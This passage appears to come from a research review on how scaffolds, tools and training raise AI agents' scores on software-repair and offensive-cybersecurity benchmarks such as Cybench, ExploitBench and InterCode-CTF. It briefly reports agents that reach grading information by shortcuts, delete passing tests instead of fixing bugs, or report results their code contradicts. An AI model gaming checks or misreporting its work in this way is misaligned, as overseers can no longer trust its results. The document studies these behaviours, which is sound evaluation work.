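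A question also gives the agent less information than a plan does. It indicates what to look for next, but an agent that answers wrongly may base its later steps on the mistake. A stronger test of planning would supply the correct answer after each question, as the repair experiments supplied locations and tests, and measure how often the agent completes the remaining steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four scaffolds, with three attempts per task. One scaffold used a pseudoterminal to keep a session open so that the agent could use interactive programs.

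| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: guided | GPT-4o: unguided | GPT-4o: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, plan and thought before each command | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Command only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The pseudoterminal seems to have helped Claude and hindered GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it offers more options but is more complicated to use. However, each task is worth 2.5 points, so the largest difference from the standard scaffold is only four tasks. The experiment is too small to show whether interactive tools help a strong model and hurt a weaker one.

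### When information matters more than tools

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent with and without published descriptions of the flaws it had to exploit, keeping its tools the same. They used 15 publicly known flaws in real software, nearly all from a public database that describes each flaw but often gives no instructions for exploiting it. The agent had a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter, in a scaffold of only 91 lines. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at pass@5 with the descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

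The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory from training doesn't explain the high score. However, the agent may have found information online beyond the description it was given, since it could use that description to search the web.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. Even so, failure to find the flaw could account for nearly the whole drop in success, and the descriptions may not have helped with the exploitation itself. With a description, the agent succeeded 87% of the time when allowed five attempts, but only 40% of the time per attempt. The lower rate may be the right comparison, because without a description the agent may have found each flaw in only one of its five attempts. At a 40% success rate, it would exploit at most one flaw in five about a third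 of the time.

The agent also took about as many actions without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3), although it then had to search for the flaw as well as exploit it. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text the model could read partly explains this, and they expect better planning and exploration to help.

Weaker models, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, exploited none of the flaws even with the same tools and descriptions. The description raised GPT-4's score by 80 points but didn't help the others, so its effect depended on the model.

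### What newer models do without special help

By 2026, agents could solve the professional capture-the-flag tasks that had defeated every scaffold in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, at pass@1, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple scaffold Anthropic also used to test the model on flaws in real software. Anthropic started Claude Code in an isolated container with the project's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model chose when to run the program, add debugging code or use a debugger. The process around each run was more elaborate. The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then many copies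 worked on different files, and a final agent checked the reports. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, so its findings reflect a large budget as well as a capable model.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that its harder CTFs were very difficult for participants who had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them with agents. The models also improved, so this comparison doesn't show how much the agents' tools helped.

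The clearest comparisons between models come from benchmarks in which the agent already knows about the flaw and has to build a working exploit. To pass, the agent usually has to run code of its choice on the target. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such benchmarks, and Carlini and colleagues describe a smaller test on Firefox.

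| Test | What the agent receives | Mythos Preview | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | The flawed program and the patch that fixed it | 21 flaws | None for any other model in the same scaffold | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym: 898 flaws in many programs | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | 157 flaws | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheng and colleagues |
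| Firefox | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | 181 successes | 2 for Opus 4.6, in several hundred attempts | Carlini and colleagues |

On ExploitBench, all models had the same scaffold and up to 300 turns. One other model on the leaderboard succeeded on two flaws, but only in a scaffold its owner keeps private. These results suggest that changing the scaffold added at most two successes, while changing the model added about twenty. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators then checked the transcripts.

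ExploitGym defines success more strictly than a CTF does. The agent must retrieve a flag, and a judge model must also confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. Without the second condition, Mythos Preview's total would be 226 and Opus 4.6's would be 36, so the newer model's lead would be about sixfold instead of tenfold. Both ran in Claude Code for up to two hours with the targets' main protections switched off. *ExploitGym* also varies those protections to measure how much each one hinders an agent.

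### Whether decompilers explain progress in reverse engineering

These exploit benchmarks provide source code, the patch or a description of the flaw, so we can learn little about reverse engineering from them. AISI's suite of single tasks includes reverse engineering, but the published time horizons combine it with web attacks and other skills. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can work on closed-source software, but they don't compare tool sets.

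On InterCode-CTF's reverse-engineering tasks, the benchmark's original agent solved 7 of 27 (26%), and the plain agent with planning solved 25 of 26 (96%). The two runs differed in model, prompt format, number of turns, number of attempts and installed programs.

Better reading of code and more reliable scripts are more likely to have been the main cause than a decompiler. Turtayev and colleagues don't list a decompiler among the programs they added, although their security-focused version of Linux gives easy access to such tools. Without the added programs, the agent solved three fewer tasks across all categories. Even if all three were reverse-engineering tasks, it would still have solved 22 of 26 in that category. However, high-school puzzles are weak evidence about large commercial programs, where a decompiler should save far more work.

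A direct test would give the same model the same compiled programs in four versions:

| Version | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Shell and Python only | The baseline |
| With a disassembler | The value of readable instructions |
| With a decompiler as well | The value of reconstructed code |
| With the original source code | What the decompiler fails to recover |

If scores jump when the agent gets the decompiler and barely rise further with the source code, the decompiler removes most of the difficulty. If the agent fails even with the source code, it struggles either to understand the program or to write the script that uses what it learned. The evaluator could tell which by giving it a correct explanation of the program in plain English and asking only for the script.

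A strong model can write a basic disassembler in Python or install one from the internet, so the baseline transcripts need to be checked for this. Running both an old and a new model in all four versions would also show whether decompilers have become more or less important.

### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these security skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

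If general improvements are the cause, scores on software and security tasks should rise together, and they roughly have. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks is close to the 4.2 months it derived for software tasks from METR's data. The similar rates are consistent with a shared cause, but separate specialised training in each area could also have progressed at the same speed.

Mythos Preview's results are harder to explain by a general gain in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On software, adding the model to METR's data shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. A purely general gain should have put the model about equally far ahead in both fields.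 But METR's tasks are too short to measure the model properly, so its lead in software may be larger than it seems.

Skill at patching flaws doesn't automatically bring skill at exploiting them, at least until it reaches a high level. A month before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its success rate at developing exploits without human help was close to zero.

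A gradual general improvement could still produce a sudden jump in working exploits, because an exploit works only if every part of it does. Carlini and colleagues found this pattern when they ran each model once from about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and ten at level 5.

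ExploitBench gives similar evidence. It divides each exploit into 16 capabilities that a program can check, which is a finer division than Cybench's subtasks. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past it.

The benchmark also allows a partial test of autonomy. One version of the scaffold adds messages urging a model to continue if it stops before using its turns. If older models had failed mainly by stopping early, these messages should have produced some complete exploits. Cheng and colleagues report none in either version for any other model, so stopping early can't by itself explain the older models' failures. The test can't separate better coding from better reasoning, since building the later parts of an exploit takes both.

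Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at developing exploits, but was unsure whether it was better at finding flaws. After its release, 21 organisations published far more serious vulnerabilities, but spending on the search also rose sharply. Mythos Preview added little where earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If general improvement in code and reasoning explains the advance in exploits, it should help with finding flaws too. An evaluator could test that explanation further by giving old and new models the same budget to search the same code.

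Outsiders also can't verify what Anthropic trained the model on. Even without a dedicated security programme, ordinary coding data could contain many security problems.

### Single tasks compared with the 32-step range

AISI, which is outside the company, tests models on both short puzzles and long attacks. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of single apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to the trade publication UC Today. AISI found a clearer difference on the 32-step range, where Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

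Apprentice tasks are now too easy to show differences in skill between the best models, so results on them can't show whether Mythos Preview has better skills than its rivals or is only better at combining them. Mythos Preview did very well on harder single tasks, solving all six of the longest ones on every attempt. Each of those six would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI got that result with a simple scaffold and its standard token cap, so an elaborate scaffold or a large token budget can't explain it.

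A small improvement at each step could also produce the whole gap on the range. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *q* and stops at its first failure. Over 32 steps, the average number it completes is

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³² = *q*(1 − *q*³²)/(1 − *q*).

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate, *q*, of about 95.3%, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to about 97.6%. Halving the failure rate per step would therefore be enough to explain the higher average, and it would raise the chance of finishing the chain, *q*³², from about 21% to 46%. Opus 4.6 finished in none of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, which is lower than these estimates but within the range of chance. The estimates are rough because steps differ in difficulty and agents often get stuck at the same place, but they show that the range result doesn't require a new ability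 to plan long attacks.

An agent can also fail a task before it reaches the part that tests the relevant skill. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure doesn't measure its skill with industrial systems. A later version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

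An evaluator could test whether an agent lacks a particular skill or loses track of a long attack by starting it at different points in the chain, with the earlier steps already complete. If Opus 4.6 then completed each step as often as Mythos Preview, the newer model's advantage would be in keeping track of a long attack. If Opus 4.6 still failed the same steps, the advantage would be in the skills those steps require.

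High-level actions are another way to test whether an agent struggles with choosing steps or carrying them out. For example, the scaffold could provide a single command that surveys a network and let conventional software handle the details. If a model scores much better with such commands, it was probably choosing the right steps before but making mistakes in carrying them out. If its score stays the same, its choice of steps is more likely the weakness.

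## Tracing gains to training

If a newer model beats an older one in the same scaffold, with the same tools and token budget, the gain comes from the model. Developers improve models mainly through training, and any of its several stages could raise an agent's score. To measure the effect of one stage, researchers take a single starting model, change only that stage, and test the model before and after in the same scaffold. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

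### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text that includes code. A developer can then add a second period of pretraining on mostly code.

To fine-tune a model on transcripts, researchers run a strong "teacher" agent on many tasks and keep the runs that passed the tests. They then train the model, a weaker "student", to predict what the teacher wrote at each step.

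Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no teacher. The model attempts each task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, use eight attempts per task and weight attempt *i* by

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*)/(*s* + δ),

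where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward, *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Training stages affect one another. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of a Qwen model that received different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after RL. Three versions of one model aren't much evidence, but they suggest that a gain during RL can depend on earlier pretraining. Dividing a rise in score between stages therefore raises the same problem of order as dividing it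 between model and scaffold.

### Learning from a stronger agent

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful transcripts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In OpenHands, its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

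In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made tasks more cheaply by planting bugs in working code. They had a language model rewrite functions, made random changes with a program, or undid past improvements, keeping a change only if it broke a test that had passed before. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. After fine-tuning on 5,016 transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 40.2% in SWE-agent. The amount of data explains only part of this model's lead over the SWE-Gym model, because the teacher and the scaffold also differ. Fine-tuning on 500 SWE-smith transcripts from older teachers gave a score of 28.2%.

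Yang, Lieret and colleagues also varied the training data for a smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. The student's pass rate was 9.2% when the bugs in the training tasks were created by undoing real improvements, 8.8% when they came from rewriting functions, and 8.6% when they came from random changes. It was only 5.7% when a model was asked to insert bugs on purpose. Each score has a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three are indistinguishable. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects the transcripts came from.

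*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) argues that models learn more from real tasks than from artificial ones. Its training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 64.0%. In a controlled comparison, SWE-smith's data produced a slightly worse student than the much smaller SWE-Gym set. The comparison seems to conflict with the SWE-smith experiment, in which real and random changes gave nearly the same results. Realism may matter more for larger students and datasets, or the slight difference may be due to chance.

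Imitation can't explain how the best models improved, because they have no stronger agent to copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in SWE-agent, 18 points above the model trained to imitate it. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of a student model's own successful transcripts to its training data, the model's pass rate on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

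A model can improve through RL without copying a stronger one. Du, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three scaffolds on 2,699 tasks, none of them from projects in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Scaffold | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 491 transcripts | OpenHands | 7.0% | 20.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, 5,016 transcripts | SWE-agent | 6.8% | 40.2% | Yang, Lieret and colleagues |
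| RL, 2,699 tasks | OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | Du, Jiang and colleagues |
| RL, 2,699 tasks | Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | Du, Jiang and colleagues |
| RL, 2,699 tasks | OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | Du, Jiang and colleagues |

The reported RL gains are probably somewhat too high. Du, Jiang and colleagues tested the model on the benchmark repeatedly during training and reported the peak, which favours lucky runs. If we treat the scores as separate samples, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points. But all three scores rose, and *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a similar gain from RL, from 27.6% to 33.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 61.4% after RL.

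The choice of tasks can determine whether RL works at all. Du, Jiang and colleagues had another model attempt each candidate task four times and kept the tasks it solved one to three times. Training on 951 tasks from the full range they had kept gave an average score of 67.1% after the first phase, while training on 951 unscreened tasks left the model where it had started. The screening model had never solved 72.7% of the unscreened tasks and had always solved another 13.4%. For most of the unscreened tasks, the trained model's eight attempts therefore probably all earned the same reward, which gave it nothing to learn from.

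In fine-tuning, by contrast, task difficulty hardly mattered. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained student models on transcripts from tasks at four levels of difficulty. The models scored between 10.8% and 13.6%, with no clear trend by difficulty. The transcripts used for fine-tuning are all successes, so even an easy task gives the student something to imitate.

The reward also matters, because RL reinforces whatever behaviour earns it. Du, Jiang and colleagues found that agents could reach grading information by shortcuts, so they hid the project history and restricted the network to avoid training the model to cheat. Some researchers avoid running tests. SWE-RL, an earlier project, rewarded patches for resembling the text of the real fix, which takes little compute but penalises correct fixes that are written differently.

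*SWE-RM* (2025) ablates the reward by comparing four kinds of feedback: test results, scores from a second model that judges the attempt without running code, both together, and scores from a poorly calibrated judge. The poorly calibrated judge is about as good as the first judge at picking the best of several patches, so the comparison tests whether that skill is enough to make a judge useful in training.

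### Coding skill, tool habits or persistence

Much of what early fine-tuning taught models seems to have been how to work as an agent. In Pan and colleagues' study, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 3.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks in OpenHands before fine-tuning and 15.3% after. Without fine-tuning, the same model solved 19.0% in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages. The model could already write many of the fixes, but it couldn't organise the open-ended run that OpenHands requires.

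*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested transfer by fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 576 transcripts of another open model, GLM-4.7, working in Claude Code. Each run had a planning phase, in which the agent explored the project without changing it, and then a repair phase. Training on both phases raised the pass rate from 42.8% to 52.8%. Training on the planning phase alone raised it to 53.8%, even though that training included no examples of edits. *DCAS* concludes that the fine-tuned model learned how to structure its work. The model could also have learned from the same transcripts how to use Claude Code's tools for reading files.

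The other test is *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), which gave the 32-billion-parameter SWE-smith model a different job, writing single methods for the Django project. Inside SWE-agent, it did better than the model it started from, but without a scaffold it did not. Its own score was higher without the scaffold (66.6) than inside it, where it scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with 75. The test covered one project and one kind of task, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning never improves coding.

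Persistence is harder to assess. More than a quarter of the SWE-smith model's runs on SWE-bench Verified contained at least ten similar actions in a row, compared with under 4% of its teacher's, and the runs with such a sequence failed 89% of the time. But when Yang, Lieret and colleagues changed the scaffold to interrupt the repetition, the pass rate did not seem to improve. Repetition may mostly be a sign that an agent is already stuck, so training an agent to avoid it might not help much.

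RL changed other habits. In the OpenHands run, Du, Jiang and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour early and late in training:

| Behaviour | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Different files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Turns per run | 46.6 | 83.1 |
| Success after a command had failed | 63.9% | 66.8% |

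After training, the agent investigated and checked more, but it became only slightly better at recovering from errors. Longer runs are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because in Claude Code the average run grew by only about a quarter, from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens, and the score rose almost as much as in OpenHands. Limiting the trained model to the number of turns the untrained one used would measure how much of the gain depends on length.

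Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve on some attempts. If so, the average score should rise while the best of many attempts stays the same. Cursor found that both rose for Composer 2 and concluded that RL had also widened the range of problems the model could solve. But better reliability on very hard tasks can also raise both scores, unless the number of attempts is very large. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task solves it at least once in 16 attempts 28% of the time, and one with a 10% chance does so 81% of the time.

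### Whether the gains survive in another scaffold

A model that has learned to repair software should keep most of its gain when the scaffold changes. Thangarajah and colleagues ran four fine-tuned models and the untrained models behind them in four scaffolds. They emphasise that every fine-tuned model scored much lower in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. But the untrained models' scores also depend on the scaffold, and one of them fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-swe-agent. Subtracting each untrained model's score gives the gain from training, in points:

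| Model and what it trained on | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego (OpenHands transcripts) | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius (OpenHands transcripts) | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA (another pipeline) | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1 (several formats) | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

Fifteen of the 16 results are positive, so the models learned something that they could use elsewhere. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. SWE-Lego writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't parse, so most of those runs contained no usable action. The OpenHands column may slightly favour the fine-tuned models, because their scores there are published results rather than new runs.

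Thangarajah and colleagues' student model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, which produced its training transcripts, but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. The two smaller gains could be due to chance. They also report that the student scored 57.2% in a newer version of Claude Code when it wrote a plan first, compared with 42.8% for the untrained model in the old version without a plan. Part of that difference may come from the update or the planning step.

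Renaming the tools tests habit more precisely, because the tools still do the same things. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols and kept the descriptions of what each action does. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, fine-tuning raised Gemma3-4B's score from 7.5 to 30.5 with the original names. With the new names, the trained model averaged 7.5 and the untrained one 6.0, so the gain shrank from 23 points to 1.5. Other models kept more of their gains, and models without this training usually handled the new names well.

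These were mostly small models, and none of the tasks involved repairing software. Gu and colleagues also studied imitation, in which a student copies the teacher's exact wording. RL may create weaker habits of this kind because it rewards any wording that leads to success, but RL in a single scaffold also exposes the model to only one set of names. Running the same test on repair agents would take little compute.

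Showing transfer between programming languages requires the same model's scores before and after training. Yang, Lieret and colleagues built SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, partly to measure such transfer. Composer 2's score of 73.7% on that benchmark is not by itself evidence of transfer, because the model's developer may have trained it on all nine languages.

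### Training on capture-the-flag transcripts

Two projects from 2025 trained models to imitate transcripts of CTF attempts. One of them, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 public CTF challenges into working environments and fine-tuned models on 486 transcripts. It reports improvements of up to 9.9% over strong baselines on three CTF benchmarks, so the usual gain is smaller. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work, although a captured flag would make a reliable reward.

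*Cyber-Zero* (2025) converts competitors' written solutions into simulated transcripts without running the puzzles. If a student improves after training on these transcripts, it must be learning how to approach a puzzle, since they contain no feedback from a real system. *Cyber-Zero* also introduced an improved scaffold and repaired faulty puzzles, which made up 6% of existing benchmarks. To isolate the effect of training, an evaluator would have to run the untrained model in the new scaffold on the repaired puzzles. Both projects use written solutions, so the evaluator should also check that none of these solutions describes a puzzle in the test set.

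### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A company that sells an agent can train the model in the product's scaffold. Cursor did this with Composer 2, using tools and a structure equivalent to those its customers have. The training also covered compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier record. RL rewards these summaries if the run succeeds. Cursor reports that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for summaries with a separate prompt. The skill would be of no use in a scaffold that shortens the record some other way.

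*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trains the model with RL while also revising the scaffold's tools and its hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. Removing the new tools and hooks from the finished agent lowered its pass rate by up to 7.7 points. We can't attribute that drop to the scaffold alone, because the model had trained with those tools, and a model that hadn't might have gained much less from them.

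Practice could likewise explain part of the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code on SWE-Bench Pro. To tell practice from a better scaffold, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one in Claude Code and one in the standard scaffold, and test each copy in both scaffolds. If Claude Code is simply better, both copies should score higher in it. Each copy should have an advantage in the scaffold it trained in if practice matters. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model because they can't train the second copy.

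Du, Jiang and colleagues have already done the training, which is the expensive half of this experiment. They trained three copies of an open model, each in a different scaffold, and released them, but their main results cover each copy only in its own scaffold. Testing the other six combinations of copy and scaffold would show how much of each gain comes from practice with the scaffold used in training.

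The indirect evidence is mixed. KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, an open model whose developers report its scores in Claude Code, scored 3.4 points higher than the model it started from in Claude Code and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. But it also scored 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, and differences of this size could be chance. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are much stronger models, scored above 95% in all three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested, so their performance doesn't seem to depend on a particular scaffold, though scores that high leave little room for a difference to appear. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that joint training could eventually make new models worse in other companies' scaffolds. Evaluators could detect this by running each new version of a model in an unchanged outside scaffold.

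### Converting gains into pretraining compute

Improvements in training, tools and scaffolds are easier to compare if they have a common unit. Davidson and co-authors proposed one in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's pretraining compute to raise its score as much as the improvement does. If *S*(*C*) is the score of a model pretrained with compute *C*, and *S*′(*C*) is its score with the improvement, then the gain *g* satisfies

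*S*(*gC*) = *S*′(*C*).

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson and co-authors found that some improvements were equivalent to using 10 to 100 times the pretraining compute. LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible sequences of actions, was equivalent to about 10 times.

In SWE-Gym, fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands from 1.8% to 10.6%. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.0% before fine-tuning. If both were pretrained on the same amount of text, the larger model took about 4.6 times as much compute, so fine-tuning raised the score more than that extra compute did. Extending the line between the two models' scores before fine-tuning, with compute on a log scale, suggests that matching 10.6% would take roughly 13 times the smaller model's pretraining compute.

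This number is very sensitive to how it is measured. Drawing the line in log-odds instead of percentage points reduces it to about 7. Changing the scaffold and the training method reduces it much further, to about 1.5. In Moatless Tools, on SWE-bench Lite, the smaller untrained model scored 7.0% and the larger one 19.0%, and training the smaller one on its own successes raised its score only to 10.0%. The measure also leaves out any extra compute used to run the agent, a serious omission for a scaffold like LATS that tries many paths. And if an improvement fixes something that no amount of pretraining would fix, such as an unreadable format for tool calls, it has no compute-equivalent gain.

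For closed models, outsiders usually lack the numbers for this calculation, because developers rarely publish training ablations or say which tasks and scaffolds they used in RL. Even Cursor ran its pretraining experiment on a smaller model than the one it sells. Comparing successive versions doesn't solve the problem, because a developer may change every stage of training between them. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in Du, Jiang and colleagues' three scaffolds. The models are the same size and anyone can download them, but outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the newer one had better pretraining data, more fine-tuning or more RL.

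## Sorting failed runs by cause

Outsiders can't see how a developer trained a closed model, but they can often read transcripts of its runs. Researchers commonly sort a sample of failed runs by what seems to have gone wrong. If an old model often failed by repeating commands that didn't work and a newer one rarely does, better recovery from mistakes looks like one cause of the higher score. METR used this kind of evidence in 2025 to explain the growth in time horizons.

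### How to sort the runs

The evaluator samples each model's failed runs at random, ideally from the same tasks and the same scaffold. The evaluator should first set aside runs that failed because of a faulty task, like those the SWE-Bench Pro V2 audit found.

It helps to define failure types after reading some runs, because a list made in advance may miss what agents do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which presents a collection of agent tasks, used language models to describe the main cause of each failure in one sentence, such as "deleted a previously-passing test rather than fixing the bug". The researchers then grouped these sentences into 16 candidate types.

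The definitions also have to cover runs that fit two types. METR gives each run one label, while *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user adds requests along the way, allows several. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of the 143 transcripts in the TRAIL dataset contain more than one marked error, with an average of four, so a single label per transcript leaves out most of the errors.

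Failure counts from different studies are rarely comparable because the studies categorize failures differently. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) sorts failures into types such as wrong solution, incorrect file, syntax error and endless file reading. If an agent submitted a faulty patch without checking it, *SWE-Bench Pro* would probably classify the failure as a wrong solution, but METR would classify it as abandoning the task.

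Two people should then label the runs independently, preferably without knowing which model produced them. Cohen's kappa can again correct their agreement for chance. If both people use four labels for 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of runs, they would agree on 34% by chance, so agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of 0.70. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 on 50 transcripts of research tasks, but only in their fifth round. They agreed less when labelling a failure meant judging the agent's thinking than when the failure left visible evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report.

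*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) used a less formal method on 120 transcripts from three repair agents. Some of the researchers labelled the steps and discussed uncertain cases with the others. Discussion settles the cases a reader finds doubtful, but measuring how often a second reader would disagree requires independent labels. The sample included about 10 successful runs per agent, which is good practice because a mistake that is just as common in successful runs is unlikely to explain the failures.

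Finally, each count needs a confidence interval. If 12 of 30 failures are of one type, the 95% interval for that type's share is 25% to 58%. If 120 of 300 failures are of that type, the interval narrows to 35% to 46%.

### METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1

Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. The table gives their count of each type of failure, with a 95% Wilson interval for that type's share of the model's failures.

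| Type | Definition | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | The plan is unworkable, or the chosen tools can't carry it out | 4 (5–29%) | 6 (9–35%) |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | An error in calculation or logic at a crucial step makes the run fail | 6 (9–36%) | 7 (11–39%) |
| Premature abandonment | The agent stops partway and submits a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 (14–43%) | 16 (34–66%) |
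| Repeating failed actions | The agent keeps doing something that makes no progress, without trying another approach | 12 (24–56%) | 2 (2–20%) |
| Other | | 1 (1–16%) | 1 (1–16%) |

The fall in repeated actions is unlikely to be due to chance. If repeated actions made up the same share of both models' failures, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. For the rise in abandonment, the figure is about 7%. The share of reasoning errors barely changed, but with so few runs, the two models' true shares could differ by 20 percentage points.

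METR also had contractors read every run by every model in five groups of tasks on which newer models did much better. These included reverse engineering, CTFs and training machine-learning models. The paper gives examples from this reading:

- **Recovering from mistakes.** GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash in a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made several bad edits on the same task, but then rewrote the whole file successfully.
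- **Using tools.** GPT-3 got the format of its tool calls wrong even after a reminder. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line at a time with separate shell commands, while o1-preview edited files on the same task without difficulty.
- **Reasoning.** When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year. The newer o1-preview also included older ones.

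The contractors also found lasting weaknesses. Agents often guessed how an interface worked and read its manual only after an error. In one CTF, they tried one text encoding after another on a file, when a standard command would have identified the right one.

### What METR's counts can support

Kwa and colleagues suggest four main causes for the rise in time horizons, but the failure counts support only part of this explanation.

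| Stated cause | Evidence in the failure counts | Evidence from general reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to mistakes | Repeated actions fell from 12 to 2 | Examples of recovery |
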